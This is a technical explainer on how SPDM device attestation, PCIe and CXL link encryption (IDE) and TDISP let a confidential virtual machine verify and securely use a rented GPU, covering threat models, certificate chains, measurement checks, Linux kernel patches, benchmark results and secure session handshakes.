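# SPDM, PCIe and CXL link encryption, and TDISP for attesting accelerators

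## Why a protected virtual machine cannot simply trust a GPU

SPDM, IDE and TDISP are industry standards for connecting a device, such as a graphics processor (GPU), to a virtual machine whose owner does not trust the computer it runs on. SPDM lets a device prove its identity and report its firmware. IDE encrypts the link between the device and the CPU. TDISP freezes the device's configuration so that the virtual machine can check it before sending anything secret. AI companies have a particular interest in these standards because they often rent GPUs from cloud providers, and the data crossing the link includes model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and users' prompts.

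A virtual machine (VM) is a computer implemented in software, with its own operating system. The hypervisor is the host program that runs many VMs, called guests, on one physical server, and it can normally read and write all of a guest's memory and registers. Encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a processor has to compute on plaintext, so whoever controls the hypervisor can copy the data while it is in use. Cloud operators respond with background checks, access audits and network segmentation. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* that these controls are administrative and leave the underlying architecture unchanged.

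A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a chip that protects code and data from being read or altered, even by the machine's operator. A confidential virtual machine extends that protection to an entire VM. AMD sells this technology as SEV-SNP and Intel sells it as TDX, while Arm has a design called CCA. In AMD's version, the processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key the hypervisor never holds, and it detects tampering when the guest next uses the memory. The processor can also sign a report of the software the guest started with. Such signed evidence is called attestation, and the party that checks it is called the verifier.

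The hypervisor still schedules the guest, allocates memory and manages the hardware, so a hostile one can choose which devices the guest is really talking to. Asad and colleagues list this power alongside rewriting page tables and injecting interrupts. SEV-SNP's protection ends at the processor package, and a GPU is outside it.

### How a processor and a GPU exchange data

PCI Express (PCIe) is the standard link between processors and GPUs or other devices. Traffic leaves the processor at a root port, may pass through one or more switches, and ends at the device. CXL is built on PCIe hardware and also carries cache and memory traffic.

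Data moves over these links in two main ways. In memory-mapped I/O (MMIO), the processor reads and writes the device's registers or memory as if they were ordinary system memory. The driver, the software that operates the device, uses MMIO to send commands. In direct memory access (DMA), the device itself reads and writes system memory, so the processor does not have to handle each byte. Bulk data such as weights travels by DMA. The IOMMU, a unit between the device and system memory, translates the addresses a device uses for DMA and blocks accesses the device is not allowed to make.

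A confidential VM divides its memory into a private part and a part it shares with the host. In its white paper on SEV-TIO, AMD (2023) explains that the IOMMU in the existing SEV-SNP design treats every device access as if host software had made it, so no device can touch private memory. This rule keeps out a maliciously programmed network card, but also the GPU that the tenant is paying for. Data for the GPU therefore has to go through a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that both the guest and the device can reach.

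### The path of one batch of weights

Suppose a confidential VM has a batch of weights in private memory, and its driver moves them to an ordinary GPU with no further protection.

1. In private memory the weights are safe from host software, which sees ciphertext at most.
2. The VM copies the weights into the bounce buffer. The hypervisor can now read them, or overwrite some of them before the GPU fetches the batch.
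3. The driver writes a command that gives the GPU the location of the data and the operation to perform. Commands also pass through shared memory or through registers the host can reach, so the host can alter a command, drop it or issue it twice.
4. The GPU starts a DMA read, and the IOMMU translates the address with tables that the hypervisor controls. The hypervisor can point the read at a different page.
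5. The packets cross the link. A person with a bus analyser or an interposer card (a board inserted between the slot and the device) can copy or change them, as can a compromised switch. Another device on the same fabric can try to pass itself off as the GPU.
6. The weights arrive in the GPU's memory. On a GPU without confidential-computing features, host administrators can read and modify that memory, and most control registers too, through address windows called base address registers (BARs), as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe.

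The VM can close some of these gaps itself. It encrypts the weights while they are still in private memory and puts only ciphertext in the bounce buffer, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival. Neither a snooping host nor someone tapping the link can then read them. NVIDIA's H100 works roughly like this. The extra copying and encryption take time, which *Exploring IO Support for Virtualization Based Trusted Execution Environment* (Wu, 2022) counts among the main drawbacks of the approach.

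For a disk or a network card, encryption in the VM is nearly the whole solution. The device only stores or forwards bytes, and the VM itself or a computer at the far end of the connection decrypts them. Disk encryption and TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, already work this way without any help from the device. A GPU, however, needs the weights in plaintext in its own memory to multiply them. It must therefore hold a decryption key, and the secrecy of the weights depends on who else could hold that key. Encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from presenting the VM with a software imitation of a GPU, accepting the key and decrypting everything. A real GPU could also run firmware that copies its memory back to the host.

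### The cryptography in brief

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. The hash of a firmware image can therefore stand for the image, because changing even one bit of the image changes the hash. A measurement is a record, usually a hash, of a device's firmware or configuration.

A digital signature uses two related keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the owner signed exactly that message. To establish who owns a public key, the verifier uses a certificate, which is a signed statement naming the owner. In a certificate chain, each key is used to sign the certificate for the next key, so the verifier only needs to get the first certificate, called the root, from a source it trusts. For a GPU, the root normally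 belongs to the manufacturer.

A report's signature remains valid even after the device's firmware changes, so an attacker could record a good report, install bad firmware, and then replay the report. The usual defence is a nonce, a random value used only once. The verifier sends a new nonce with each request and accepts a report only if the signature covers that nonce.

Key exchange lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. In the Diffie–Hellman method, both sides know a public number *g* and a large prime *p*. One picks a secret *a* and sends *g*ᵃ mod *p*, and the other picks a secret *b* and sends *g*ᵇ mod *p*. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, modulo *p*, so both get *g*ᵃᵇ mod *p*. An eavesdropper cannot feasibly compute this value from the two messages. An attacker who can change messages, however, could run a separate exchange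 with each side and relay traffic between them. To prevent this, at least one side has to sign the exchange with a key the other can verify.

The resulting secret is used to derive keys for authenticated encryption, which hides a message and exposes any change to it. The usual algorithm here, AES-GCM, takes a key, a nonce and a message and produces ciphertext plus a short tag. The receiver rejects the message if the tag does not match. The tag can also cover a header that stays readable, which is useful for packets that a switch has to route. The nonce may be predictable but must never repeat under the same key, because a repeat reveals how two messages differ and can let an attacker forge tags. Many designs use a counter as the nonce, so a replayed packet fails the check because the receiver has moved on to the next value.

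### The attacker, and what falls outside the model

Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's threat model, in which the attacker controls the boot firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the other devices in the machine. The attacker can watch and alter traffic between the processor and GPU, load different firmware onto the GPU, move the GPU from one VM to another, or pull it out of the server. The physical attacks among these once looked far-fetched. Solomon (2023), in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, attributes the change to cloud computing, because companies used to own their datacentres and employ the people in them, but many now keep their workloads in shared buildings that may be half the world away.

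The threat model excludes denial of service, because the host can refuse to run the VM or switch off the GPU, and cryptography can't prevent either. It also excludes invasive probing, in which an attacker opens the chip package to reach the wiring or memory inside. Gu and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

Protection against physical attacks that don't open a chip package is uneven. IDE exists largely to defeat interposers on the PCIe link. But Asad and colleagues treat interposers on the memory bus, which connects the processor to its memory chips, as outside SEV-SNP's threat model, and they cite recent attacks, including TEE.Fail and Battering RAM, that show such methods working in practice. An intruder stopped by link encryption at the GPU slot might get the same weights from the processor's memory instead, so a tenant still depends on the datacentre's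 locks and staff.

SEV-SNP's threat model also excludes bugs in the guest's own software and side-channel attacks, such as inferring secrets from timing or shared caches. The guest has to trust AMD, because SEV-SNP's protections depend on AMD's keys and firmware. If it admits a GPU, it has to trust a second manufacturer.

### Four questions and the standards that address them

The VM's owner needs answers to four questions before the VM sends the weights. The questions are easy to confuse, and a good answer to one is little evidence about the others.

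| Question | What can go wrong if only this one goes unanswered | Standard | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which device is this? | The VM sends its secrets to an impostor | SPDM | DMTF |
| What is it running? | A genuine GPU runs old or malicious firmware | SPDM | DMTF |
| Is the link private? | Someone between processor and GPU reads or alters the traffic | IDE, in separate PCIe and CXL versions | PCI-SIG for PCIe, CXL Consortium for CXL |
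| Is this interface bound to my virtual machine? | The host changes the GPU's settings after the check, or connects the VM to the wrong part of a shared GPU | TDISP | PCI-SIG |

The fourth question arises because one physical GPU can present several interfaces and serve several VMs at once. The hypervisor decides which interface each VM gets and where that interface's registers appear in memory, and a certificate for the GPU as a whole does not verify either decision.

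The oldest of the standards is the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* from DMTF, a non-profit industry association that works on systems management. Version 1.0.0 appeared on 22 December 2019. It covered device authentication and measurements, and version 1.1 added encrypted sessions in August 2020, according to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025). Version 1.4, released in May 2025, added algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

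ISO and IEC published SPDM as an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706:2026, in February 2026, and DMTF announced the adoption on 5 March. The standard contains SPDM 1.3.1, which dates from July 2024, so a buyer who asks only for conformity with it has not asked for the quantum-resistant algorithms.

PCI-SIG, the industry group responsible for PCIe, added IDE through a change notice that Solomon dates to late 2021. *Introducing PCIe's Integrity and Data Encryption Feature (IDE)* (Goncalves, 2023) notes that IDE then became part of PCIe 6.0. A companion notice, Component Measurement and Authentication, brought SPDM to PCIe devices at about the same time. TDISP came later and ties the two together. Wu presented its architecture in 2022, Solomon described the TDISP notice as new in January 2023, and the Linux kernel patch series *PCI/TSM* places its introduction in PCIe 6.1.

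TDISP applies to both PCIe and CXL devices, but CXL's cache and memory traffic needs separate rules, which the CXL Consortium sets. The CXL Consortium (2025) released the current specification, CXL 4.0, on 18 November 2025.

None of these documents lists acceptable devices. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) states that SPDM provides information for enforcing a security policy and leaves the policy decisions to others. A GPU can return a valid certificate chain and a correctly signed measurement of firmware that has a known vulnerability. Whether the VM then sends it the model weights depends on what the VM's owner configured the verifier to accept.

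## Device identity and firmware measurements in SPDM

In SPDM, a device's identity is a private key that its maker has certified. The maker installs a key pair during or after manufacturing and signs a certificate that links the public key to that device. The device proves its identity by signing a message with the private key. DMTF lets the maker decide how to generate keys, but strongly recommends a separate, random key for each device. If a maker gave one key to a whole product line, an attacker who extracted it from one device could impersonate all the others.

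A measurement of the device's firmware or configuration can contain the raw data instead of a hash. The device can sign its measurements with a certified key, which ties them to a particular unit.

A verifier has to check a device's identity and its firmware measurements separately, because neither implies the other. A GPU's permanent key stays the same when its firmware changes, so a valid signature from that key shows who made the GPU but not what firmware it runs. A correct measurement doesn't identify the device, because anyone with a copy of the firmware can compute and send its hash. The measurements therefore have to be signed with a certified key.

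Even signed measurements are only as reliable as the code that took them. Malicious firmware that controls which hashes the device reports will report the hashes of good firmware. So a small program in read-only memory usually measures the next stage of firmware before running it.

### Certificate chains and slots

SPDM allows three ways to build the certificate chain. In the device certificate model, the chain ends with a certificate for the device's permanent key, and the device answers challenges with that key.

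In the alias certificate model, the permanent key signs a certificate for a second key, the alias key, which the device uses to answer challenges. The device creates the alias certificate itself. It can derive the alias key partly from a measurement of its firmware, in which case different firmware produces a different key. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's GPUs similarly derive their attestation key from a fused secret and firmware measurements. The alias model links identity to firmware more closely than the device model does, but a valid alias chain doesn't show that the firmware is good, because the device would also certify an alias key for vulnerable firmware.

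The generic certificate model puts almost no requirements on the certificate chain beyond the key in its last certificate. The device's maker, its owner or a standards body may define uses for the model, but DMTF does not allow it in the device's default certificate slot.

That default position is slot 0. A device has up to eight slots, each of which stores one certificate chain. Slot 0 must hold a chain of the device or alias type, while a system integrator or a customer's IT department may fill the others. Since version 1.4, a device that supports several signature algorithms can have a group of eight slots for each, which DMTF calls a bank. If a tenant distrusts the cloud provider, it matters which chain the verifier accepts, because a chain that the provider installed in slot 3 shows that the provider vouches for the GPU, not that the manufacturer does.

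The last certificate in slot 0 should have an expiry date at the end of the year 9999, so that it doesn't expire while the hardware is in use. This also means that expiry won't invalidate the certificate of a stolen key, so a verifier has to learn about the theft from another source, such as a revocation list. SPDM also permits devices without certificates. The maker then gives the device's public key to the other side in advance, in a secure place such as the factory.

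### From negotiation to challenge

In SPDM, a requester sends requests and a responder, in this case the GPU, replies. On an ordinary server, the operating system can be the requester. *SPDM & Device Attestation*, a 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference slide deck, assigns this role to a separate trusted component when the VM doesn't trust the hypervisor.

The requester starts with three requests. GET_VERSION returns the SPDM versions the device supports, and the requester normally picks the newest one that both sides support. GET_CAPABILITIES returns flags for optional features, including whether the device can answer challenges and whether it can sign measurements. NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS lists the cryptographic algorithms the requester supports, and the device chooses among them. No signature protects these messages as they cross the link.

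Next, the requester sends GET_DIGESTS to get a hash of each certificate chain on the device. If it recognises a hash from an earlier connection, it can reuse its stored copy of that chain. Otherwise it fetches the chain with GET_CERTIFICATE, in several pieces if the chain is long, and checks each signature up to a root it trusts. The requester still has no evidence of the device's identity, because certificates are public and an impostor can copy one.

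The evidence comes from CHALLENGE. The requester sends a slot number and a 32-byte nonce. The device replies with CHALLENGE_AUTH, which contains a hash of the certificate chain, a 32-byte nonce of the device's own and a signature. If the requester asks for it, the reply also contains a single hash that summarises the device's measurements. The signature covers the transcript, meaning all the relevant messages in order:

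> transcript = negotiation messages ‖ certificate messages ‖ CHALLENGE ‖ CHALLENGE_AUTH without its signature

Here ‖ means "followed by", and each group includes both requests and responses. The requester builds the same transcript from the messages it sent and received, then checks the signature with the public key in the last certificate of the chain. If anyone changed a byte in either direction, the two transcripts differ and the check fails. If the requester reused a stored chain, the transcript omits the certificate messages it skipped, but the hash in CHALLENGE_AUTH still ties the signature to that chain.

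A replayed reply would pass only if the requester reused the same 32-byte nonce. DMTF recommends a random nonce but doesn't require one, so a requester that always sends zeros conforms to the standard but has no protection against replay. The device also adds its own unpredictable nonce to every transcript, which stops a requester from dictating exactly what the device signs.

The transcript also exposes downgrades. If a hostile hypervisor deletes the strong algorithms from the requester's list to force the device to choose a weak one, the device's transcript will contain the shortened list and the requester's will contain the full list, so signature verification will fail. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to break the weak algorithm and forge a matching signature before the requester timed out. A requester should therefore offer only algorithms strong enough to prevent such a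 forgery.

A cruder attack is to keep the requester from asking for a signature. The hypervisor could change the capability flags so that the GPU seems unable to sign anything. If the requester continues without a signature, the change goes undetected. A device that appears to lack signing support would still look legitimate, because DMTF requires the negotiation messages but leaves CHALLENGE and GET_MEASUREMENTS optional. A verifier therefore has to treat a missing signature as a failure, and a purchaser who wants attestation has to ask for those two features by name.

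Either CHALLENGE or the key exchange that opens an encrypted session can authenticate a device. In both, the device provides a signature, and DMTF treats them as equivalent.

### Reading the measurements

A device reports its measurements in blocks, each with an index number. With GET_MEASUREMENTS the requester can ask how many blocks there are, fetch one of them or fetch them all. It can also ask for a signature, and must then send a new nonce. The signature covers a separate transcript:

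> measurement log = negotiation messages ‖ every GET_MEASUREMENTS and MEASUREMENTS message so far, without the signature

The log includes the negotiation messages, so a downgrade is detectable here too. It doesn't include the certificate messages, and sending GET_MEASUREMENTS clears the transcript the device was keeping for a challenge. DMTF therefore recommends completing a challenge before requesting measurements. SPDM mixes a different text label into each type of signature, so an attacker can't pass off a challenge signature as a measurement signature.

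Signing is slow, so a requester may fetch several measurement blocks unsigned and ask for one signature at the end. But if it sends any other kind of message in between, both sides restart their log of the exchange, and the final signature no longer covers the earlier blocks. The requester should not act on any measurement until it has verified the signature.

A new nonce shows that the device signed its response recently, but the measurements in that response may be older. Some devices hash their firmware when they start and return the same values until the next reset, which SPDM allows. Devices that can recompute every measurement on request set the MEAS_FRESH_CAP capability flag. If the flag is off, getting new values requires resetting the device.

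The blocks can describe much more than a firmware image:

| What the block contains | What a verifier can do with it |
|---|---|
| Hash of read-only boot code | Compare it with the maker's value for that chip |
| Hash of updatable firmware | Compare it with the maker's value for a release |
| Hardware or firmware configuration | Check that the settings are the expected ones |
| Firmware version | Find the right set of reference values |
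| Security version number | Reject firmware older than a chosen minimum |
| Device mode | Reject a device in debugging, manufacturing or recovery mode |
| Manifest | Find out what the other blocks describe |

The manifest is necessary because DMTF lets the maker decide what indices 1 to 239 mean. Block 3 might hold a boot program's hash on one GPU and a configuration setting on another. Only two of the higher indices have fixed meanings so far, 253 for the manifest and 254 for the device mode. The maker or another standards body also defines the manifest's format, so a verifier must know the particular product to interpret it.

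A correct firmware hash doesn't make up for a bad result in the device mode block. In what DMTF calls invasive debug mode, someone with debug access may be able to read keys or alter firmware, and DMTF advises against trusting a device in that mode. The block can show whether invasive debugging is active now, and whether it has been active at any time since the last reset or since the device left manufacturing.

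Some devices combine many items into one running hash. They start with a string of zeros and, for each new item, compute

> new value = hash(old value ‖ item)

The result depends on every item and on their order, so a verifier needs the whole sequence to check it. SPDM 1.3 added a log that the device can supply for this purpose. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the signed value.

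### How the messages reach the device

SPDM defines messages, and other standards define how they are delivered. On PCIe, the usual route is Data Object Exchange (DOE), a mailbox in the device's configuration space, the registers that software reads to identify the device. The requester writes a message into the mailbox, the device processes it, and the requester reads the response. One device function can have several mailboxes, and each can serve several protocols, as Cameron and Williams (2021) explained in *PCI Data Object Exchange (DOE), Component Measurement and Authentication (CMA) / SPDM*.

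The other common route is the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP), which DMTF designed for the controllers that manage a server's hardware. It can run over slow side connections such as SMBus, so a management controller can query a GPU without going through the main processor. A device may respond on both routes, and SPDM treats each as a separate connection with its own transcript. Authentication doesn't require either route to be trustworthy. A hypervisor that controls the mailbox can drop messages, but if it alters them, signature verification fails.

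PCI-SIG's rules for using SPDM on PCIe are called Component Measurement and Authentication (CMA). The most important one, in PCIe 6.1, required a device's certificate to include the vendor, device type, revision and, where there is one, serial number given in the device's configuration space. A certificate chain from the right manufacturer shows that some genuine device holds the key, but software selects a driver by reading the vendor and device numbers in configuration space, and a malicious card can put any numbers there. *PCI/CMA* (Wunner, 2026), a proposed change to the Linux kernel, compares the certificate's copy with the registers and rejects any mismatch. A device that misuses another device's certificate would then also have to copy its numbers, and could get only the driver meant for that other device.

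PCIe 6.2 still requires the information but no longer specifies how to encode it. According to Wunner, the working group was concerned about reprogrammable cards whose identity changes when their firmware does, and it dropped the wording when members couldn't agree on a replacement. The people responsible for the text advised Linux developers to keep using the 6.1 format because existing products follow it.

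PCIe 6.1 also recommended checking that the vendor named in the certificate is the vendor who signed it. Linux can't make that check because PCI-SIG never defined how a root certificate should state its vendor number. One vendor could therefore sign certificates that make devices appear to be another vendor's. This is a problem for a general-purpose operating system that trusts dozens of hardware makers equally, but a verifier that accepts only NVIDIA's root for an NVIDIA GPU avoids it.

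CMA also sets up the session that carries the keys for IDE link encryption, as Cameron notes in *PCI/CMA*.

### Comparing measurements with reference values

A hash means nothing until someone compares it with a known value. The maker knows what each firmware release should hash to and can publish those reference values, often in a signed file called a Reference Integrity Manifest. With the file in hand, a verifier would proceed roughly as follows:

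1. Check the certificate chain up to the root it accepts for this maker, and check that nobody has revoked a certificate in it.
2. Check the signature on the measurements and confirm that it covers the verifier's own nonce.
3. Read the firmware version and fetch the reference values for that release.
4. Compare each block with its reference value, using the manifest to match them up.
5. Apply its own rules, such as a minimum security version and a ban on debug mode.

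The first four steps establish facts, mostly from information the maker supplies, while the fifth is a policy decision. A maker may still list an old release as genuine because it produced that release, but a company with valuable weights on the GPU may want nothing older than last month's release.

The standards do little to help the verifier find the reference values. PCIe 6.1 let a device's certificate contain a Reference Integrity Manifest, or a pointer to one, in place of the identifying details. Wunner finds this puzzling because the two serve different purposes, and finds no explanation of how to encode the manifest in a certificate. The Linux patch ignores the option. In practice, verifiers depend on whatever service or file the device's maker provides.

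Linux developers have argued for years over where to make the decision. One of the "contentious questions" in the 2022 conference slides was whether security policy should be fixed or set by the user. Wunner (2023) proposed in *PCI device authentication* that the kernel check the device and show the result to the administrator, who could refuse to load a driver for any device that failed.

Confidential VMs complicate this because the party that judges the evidence may be outside the machine. In local attestation, the VM checks the evidence itself, so it needs up-to-date reference values. In remote attestation, it forwards the evidence to a service that the tenant trusts, and the kernel then needs a way to receive the result. Poirier (2025) suggested in *PCI Device Authentication & Encryption* that the service issue a certificate for each approved device. A program in the VM would add the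 certificate to the kernel's list of trusted keys and ask the kernel to authenticate the device again. This was only a proposal, and the TDISP framework that Linux developers had just merged for version 6.19 contained no device authentication.

*lib* (Francis, 2026), a May 2026 patch series that implements the requester in Rust, also leaves the decision outside the kernel. Francis chose Rust because the kernel has to parse messages from a device it doesn't yet trust, according to a specification of almost 250 pages. The first version completes a challenge and marks the device "authenticated", but it doesn't compare the certificate chain with a list of trusted roots, which Francis intends to leave to software outside the kernel. Until that software exists, an impostor could create its own root and certificate and still be marked "authenticated". The series also gives programs no access to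 the evidence and no way to supply a nonce, so a remote verifier would have nothing to check. Francis had both features working in an earlier draft but postponed them to get the basic code accepted.

### Three devices that would pass some of the checks

A genuine GPU running old, vulnerable firmware has a valid certificate chain and answers the challenge correctly. Its measurements are accurate and match the maker's reference values for that release, so a verifier that checks only whether the firmware is genuine will accept the GPU. To reject it, the verifier needs a minimum security version or a list of reference values that excludes the vulnerable release. The alias model doesn't help, because the old firmware leads to a different alias key with an equally valid certificate.

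A genuine GPU with current firmware passes every check even if it is in a different server from the VM, because neither the certificate nor the measurements record its location. The nonce doesn't help, because an attacker can forward a new challenge to the distant GPU and relay the answer. A verifier could insist on a particular serial number, which would expose the substitution of a different GPU but would still accept that same GPU in a different server. SPDM identifies the holder of a key, but the VM needs other evidence that its traffic goes to that holder.

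If firmware changes after it is measured, the old signature remains valid and the verifier has no reason to doubt it. SPDM partly addresses this for updates that take effect without a reset. Outside an encrypted session, the device must ignore further requests or reply with a RequestResynch error until the requester starts again with GET_VERSION. Inside a session, the device follows a policy that the requester chose when the session began. Both rules assume that the device still obeys the standard after the change, but malicious code that has taken over its SPDM software may ignore them. The verifier's best protection against such code is a device that measures new code before running it and keeps the signing key out of that code's reach.

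In another patch for *PCI/CMA*, Wunner (2026) notes that a conventional reset wipes the device's CMA state, though a reset of a single function does not. The patch authenticates devices again after a reset and when the computer wakes from deep sleep. Poirier listed this behaviour as an obstacle to combining CMA with the TDISP framework, because it interrupts the SPDM exchange that TDISP depends on.

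### What the exchange costs

Early SPDM timings came from emulated hardware. Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023), in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, added SPDM 1.1 to a virtual random number generator in the hardware emulator QEMU. A Linux driver acted as requester, and each side authenticated the other. Start-up took about 50 milliseconds. Averaged over 100 runs, the requester's slowest steps were GET_CERTIFICATE (17.4 milliseconds, mostly spent verifying signatures) and the key exchange (13.5 milliseconds). Fetching all the measurements with one signature took 7.9 milliseconds, compared with 9.0 milliseconds when the driver fetched them one at a time.

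Alves and colleagues also built a virtual disk with SPDM and found that it added 66 milliseconds to Linux's boot time, which rose from 3.48 to 3.55 seconds. This agrees with the message timings but is weak evidence by itself, because it comes from only 15 boots with a standard deviation of 1.04 seconds. Disk traffic slowed far more. In one test, read speed fell from 2.0 gigabytes per second to 28 megabytes per second, because software was encrypting all the data as well as the start-up messages.

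A more recent prototype moved the checks into UEFI, the firmware that starts a computer before its operating system loads. In *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections*, de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues (2026) authenticated every PCIe and USB device in an emulated computer, using DOE for PCIe and MCTP for USB. The devices included a disk, a network card and a graphics card, and each device also authenticated the firmware. When they replaced the expected certificate with a wrong one, the firmware refused all the devices, including the disk, so the computer failed to start.

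The researchers booted the system 10,000 times with SPDM and 10,000 times without it:

| Average per boot | Without SPDM | With SPDM | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor instructions | 10.2 billion | 11.5 billion | 13% |
| Processor cycles | 12.4 billion | 13.4 billion | 8% |

de Freitas and colleagues describe these as increases during firmware execution, but they kept counting until the Linux login prompt appeared. The percentages therefore apply to the whole boot, and the firmware's own share must have grown by more. Cycle counts also varied a great deal, with standard deviations of 3 billion and 4.1 billion. With so many runs the difference between the averages is still clear, though it would be hard to notice in any single boot. At the processor's top speed it comes to about 0.3 seconds.

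Both experiments timed emulated devices that signed their messages on a desktop processor, while a real GPU may use a small embedded controller or a dedicated cryptographic circuit. To accommodate slow devices, SPDM lets each device declare how long its cryptographic operations may take, as a power of two in microseconds. An exponent of 20 allows about one second per reply. Even that delay would be negligible for a VM that keeps a GPU for hours, because the VM authenticates the GPU only at start-up and after a reset.

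## Secure SPDM sessions and the strength of their cryptography

An SPDM challenge shows that the holder of a device's private key just signed a reply, but it doesn't protect the messages that follow. A hypervisor could relay the challenge to a genuine GPU, pass the signed reply back, and then send the requester its own messages, which would look no different from the GPU's.

In a session, the two sides agree on secret keys in the same exchange that proves the device's identity. Every later message carries a tag that only someone with those keys can compute. The hypervisor can still relay messages to a GPU in another server, but it can't read them or insert its own. TDISP commands and the keys for IDE link encryption travel inside the session, so anyone who breaks it can undermine both.

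### The handshake

A session starts with two requests and two replies, which use message authentication codes (MACs) as well as signatures. A MAC is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key, and anyone with the same key can check it. SPDM uses HMAC, which computes the tag with a hash function.

1. The requester generates a temporary Diffie–Hellman key pair and sends the public value *g*ᵃ in KEY_EXCHANGE. The message also contains 32 random bytes, half of a session number and the slot of the certificate chain that the device should use.
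2. The device generates its own temporary pair and replies with KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP, which contains *g*ᵇ, its own random bytes and the other half of the session number. It signs the transcript with its certified key, derives the first session keys from *g*ᵃᵇ and adds a MAC.
3. The requester checks the signature, derives the same keys and checks the MAC. It then sends FINISH, which contains a MAC over the whole exchange so far.
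4. The device checks that MAC and replies with FINISH_RSP. Both sides now derive the keys for application data.

The device's signature covers this transcript:

> transcript = negotiation messages ‖ hash of the certificate chain ‖ KEY_EXCHANGE ‖ KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP without its signature and MAC

If the hypervisor replaces *g*ᵃ with its own value to run a separate exchange with each side, the device signs a transcript containing that value. The requester's copy contains *g*ᵃ, so signature verification fails. The hypervisor can't sign a corrected transcript because it doesn't have the device's private key. The MAC shows that the device has derived the right session keys, which the signature can't show.

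The requester can use KEY_EXCHANGE, like CHALLENGE, to ask for the summary hash of the device's measurements. The signature covers that hash, so the requester learns the firmware's state and the device's identity from the same message that sets up the session.

The keys come from a chain of calculations. In simplified form:

> handshake secret = HMAC(salt, *g*ᵃᵇ)
>
> handshake keys = expand(handshake secret, transcript up to KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP)
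>
> data keys = expand(master secret, transcript up to FINISH_RSP)

Here "expand" is a function that turns one secret into several keys, and another HMAC derives the master secret from the handshake secret. Each direction has its own keys in each phase. Because the keys depend on the transcript, two sides that saw different messages would derive different keys and be unable to decrypt each other's messages.

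Both sides normally encrypt FINISH and FINISH_RSP with the handshake keys. If both declare that they want the handshake in the clear, they send these messages unencrypted, and the device sends its MAC in FINISH_RSP instead of KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP.

DMTF recommends a new Diffie–Hellman key pair for every session but doesn't require one. If both sides follow this advice and delete the temporary keys afterwards, someone who later steals the GPU's identity key still can't decrypt recorded sessions, a property called forward secrecy. Reusing a key pair weakens this protection.

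If the device updates its firmware during the session, by default it must end the session once the new code takes effect. The requester can instead let the device apply its own policy, but then the session may continue on firmware that nobody has checked. If the device sets a heartbeat period, each side ends the session after two periods without traffic.

### Authenticating the requester

Only the device proves its identity by default. The MAC in FINISH shows that its sender also sent KEY_EXCHANGE, but the sender could be anyone, including the hypervisor. A GPU therefore can't assume that an encrypted session comes from the tenant's VM.

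To authenticate the requester, a device sets a flag in KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP, and the requester must then include a signature in FINISH. The device needs the requester's certificate chain to check the signature. Because devices can only send responses in SPDM, the device puts its request for the chain inside a response, and the requester answers in its next message. The two sides can skip this step if the device kept the chain from an earlier connection. An older method authenticated both sides through CHALLENGE, but DMTF deprecated it in version 1.2.

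### Pre-shared keys

Some devices are too simple to handle signatures or certificates. For them, SPDM has a mode based on a pre-shared key (PSK), a secret that both sides already hold, perhaps installed by the manufacturer. The key should have at least 128 bits, and DMTF recommends 256. A device doesn't have to store the key, because it can recompute it from a hint sent by the requester and a secret in its fuses.

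The messages are PSK_EXCHANGE, PSK_EXCHANGE_RSP, PSK_FINISH and PSK_FINISH_RSP. They contain random values and MACs, but no signatures or Diffie–Hellman values, and the PSK replaces *g*ᵃᵇ in the key calculation. A correct MAC proves knowledge of the PSK, so each side authenticates the other without certificates.

This simpler mode lacks forward secrecy, so anyone who obtains the PSK can work out the keys of every session they have recorded. The mode is weaker still if the device can't generate a nonce, because the device then contributes nothing to the keys and the session starts without PSK_FINISH. An attacker can then replay an old PSK_EXCHANGE to make the device open a bogus session, but can't read anything in it without the PSK or the old session keys.

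A PSK session also has no connection to an earlier challenge. A requester might verify a GPU's certificate and then open a PSK session with another device that has the key. DMTF advises against opening a PSK session after receiving a signed response, unless something else ties the signer to the holder of the PSK.

### Messages inside a session

DMTF's *Secured Messages using SPDM Specification* (2025), also known as DSP0277, defines the format of messages once a session has keys. Version 1.3 has these fields:

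| Field | Length | Encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| Session number | 4 bytes | No |
| Sequence number | Set by the transport; usually left out | No |
| Length of the rest | 4 bytes | No |
| Length of the application data | 4 bytes | Yes |
| Application data | Variable | Yes |
| Random padding | Variable | Yes |
| MAC | 16 bytes by default | No |

The MAC covers every other field, including the readable ones. Padding can hide the true length of the data, which could reveal what kind of command a message contains, but the padding may have zero length.

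Each message needs a different nonce for authenticated encryption, and neither side ever transmits it. Both calculate it from a counter:

> nonce = initial value XOR sequence number

SPDM uses XOR to combine an initial value from the key calculation, bit by bit, with a sequence number. Each direction has its own sequence number, which starts at zero and rises by one with each message. If the hypervisor deletes, repeats or reorders a message, the receiver's sequence number no longer matches, and the MAC check fails. The receiver can report a decryption error, after which the other side should end the session.

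A session is encrypted only if both sides declare that they support encryption. They declare support for MACs separately, so a session can have MACs without encryption. In that case, the hypervisor can't alter the messages but can read all of them, including any link encryption keys they contain. A requester should therefore refuse to send secrets to a device that doesn't declare encryption support, just as it should refuse a device that claims it can't sign.

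Long sessions need new keys before the counter runs out. The default limit is 2⁶⁴ messages, and either side can set a lower one. To change its sending key, the requester sends KEY_UPDATE, and the device derives the new key and acknowledges. The requester then sends a second KEY_UPDATE protected by the new key. This confirms that the change worked, so the device can discard the old key. The counter returns to zero. A device can change its own sending key by placing the same request inside a reply.

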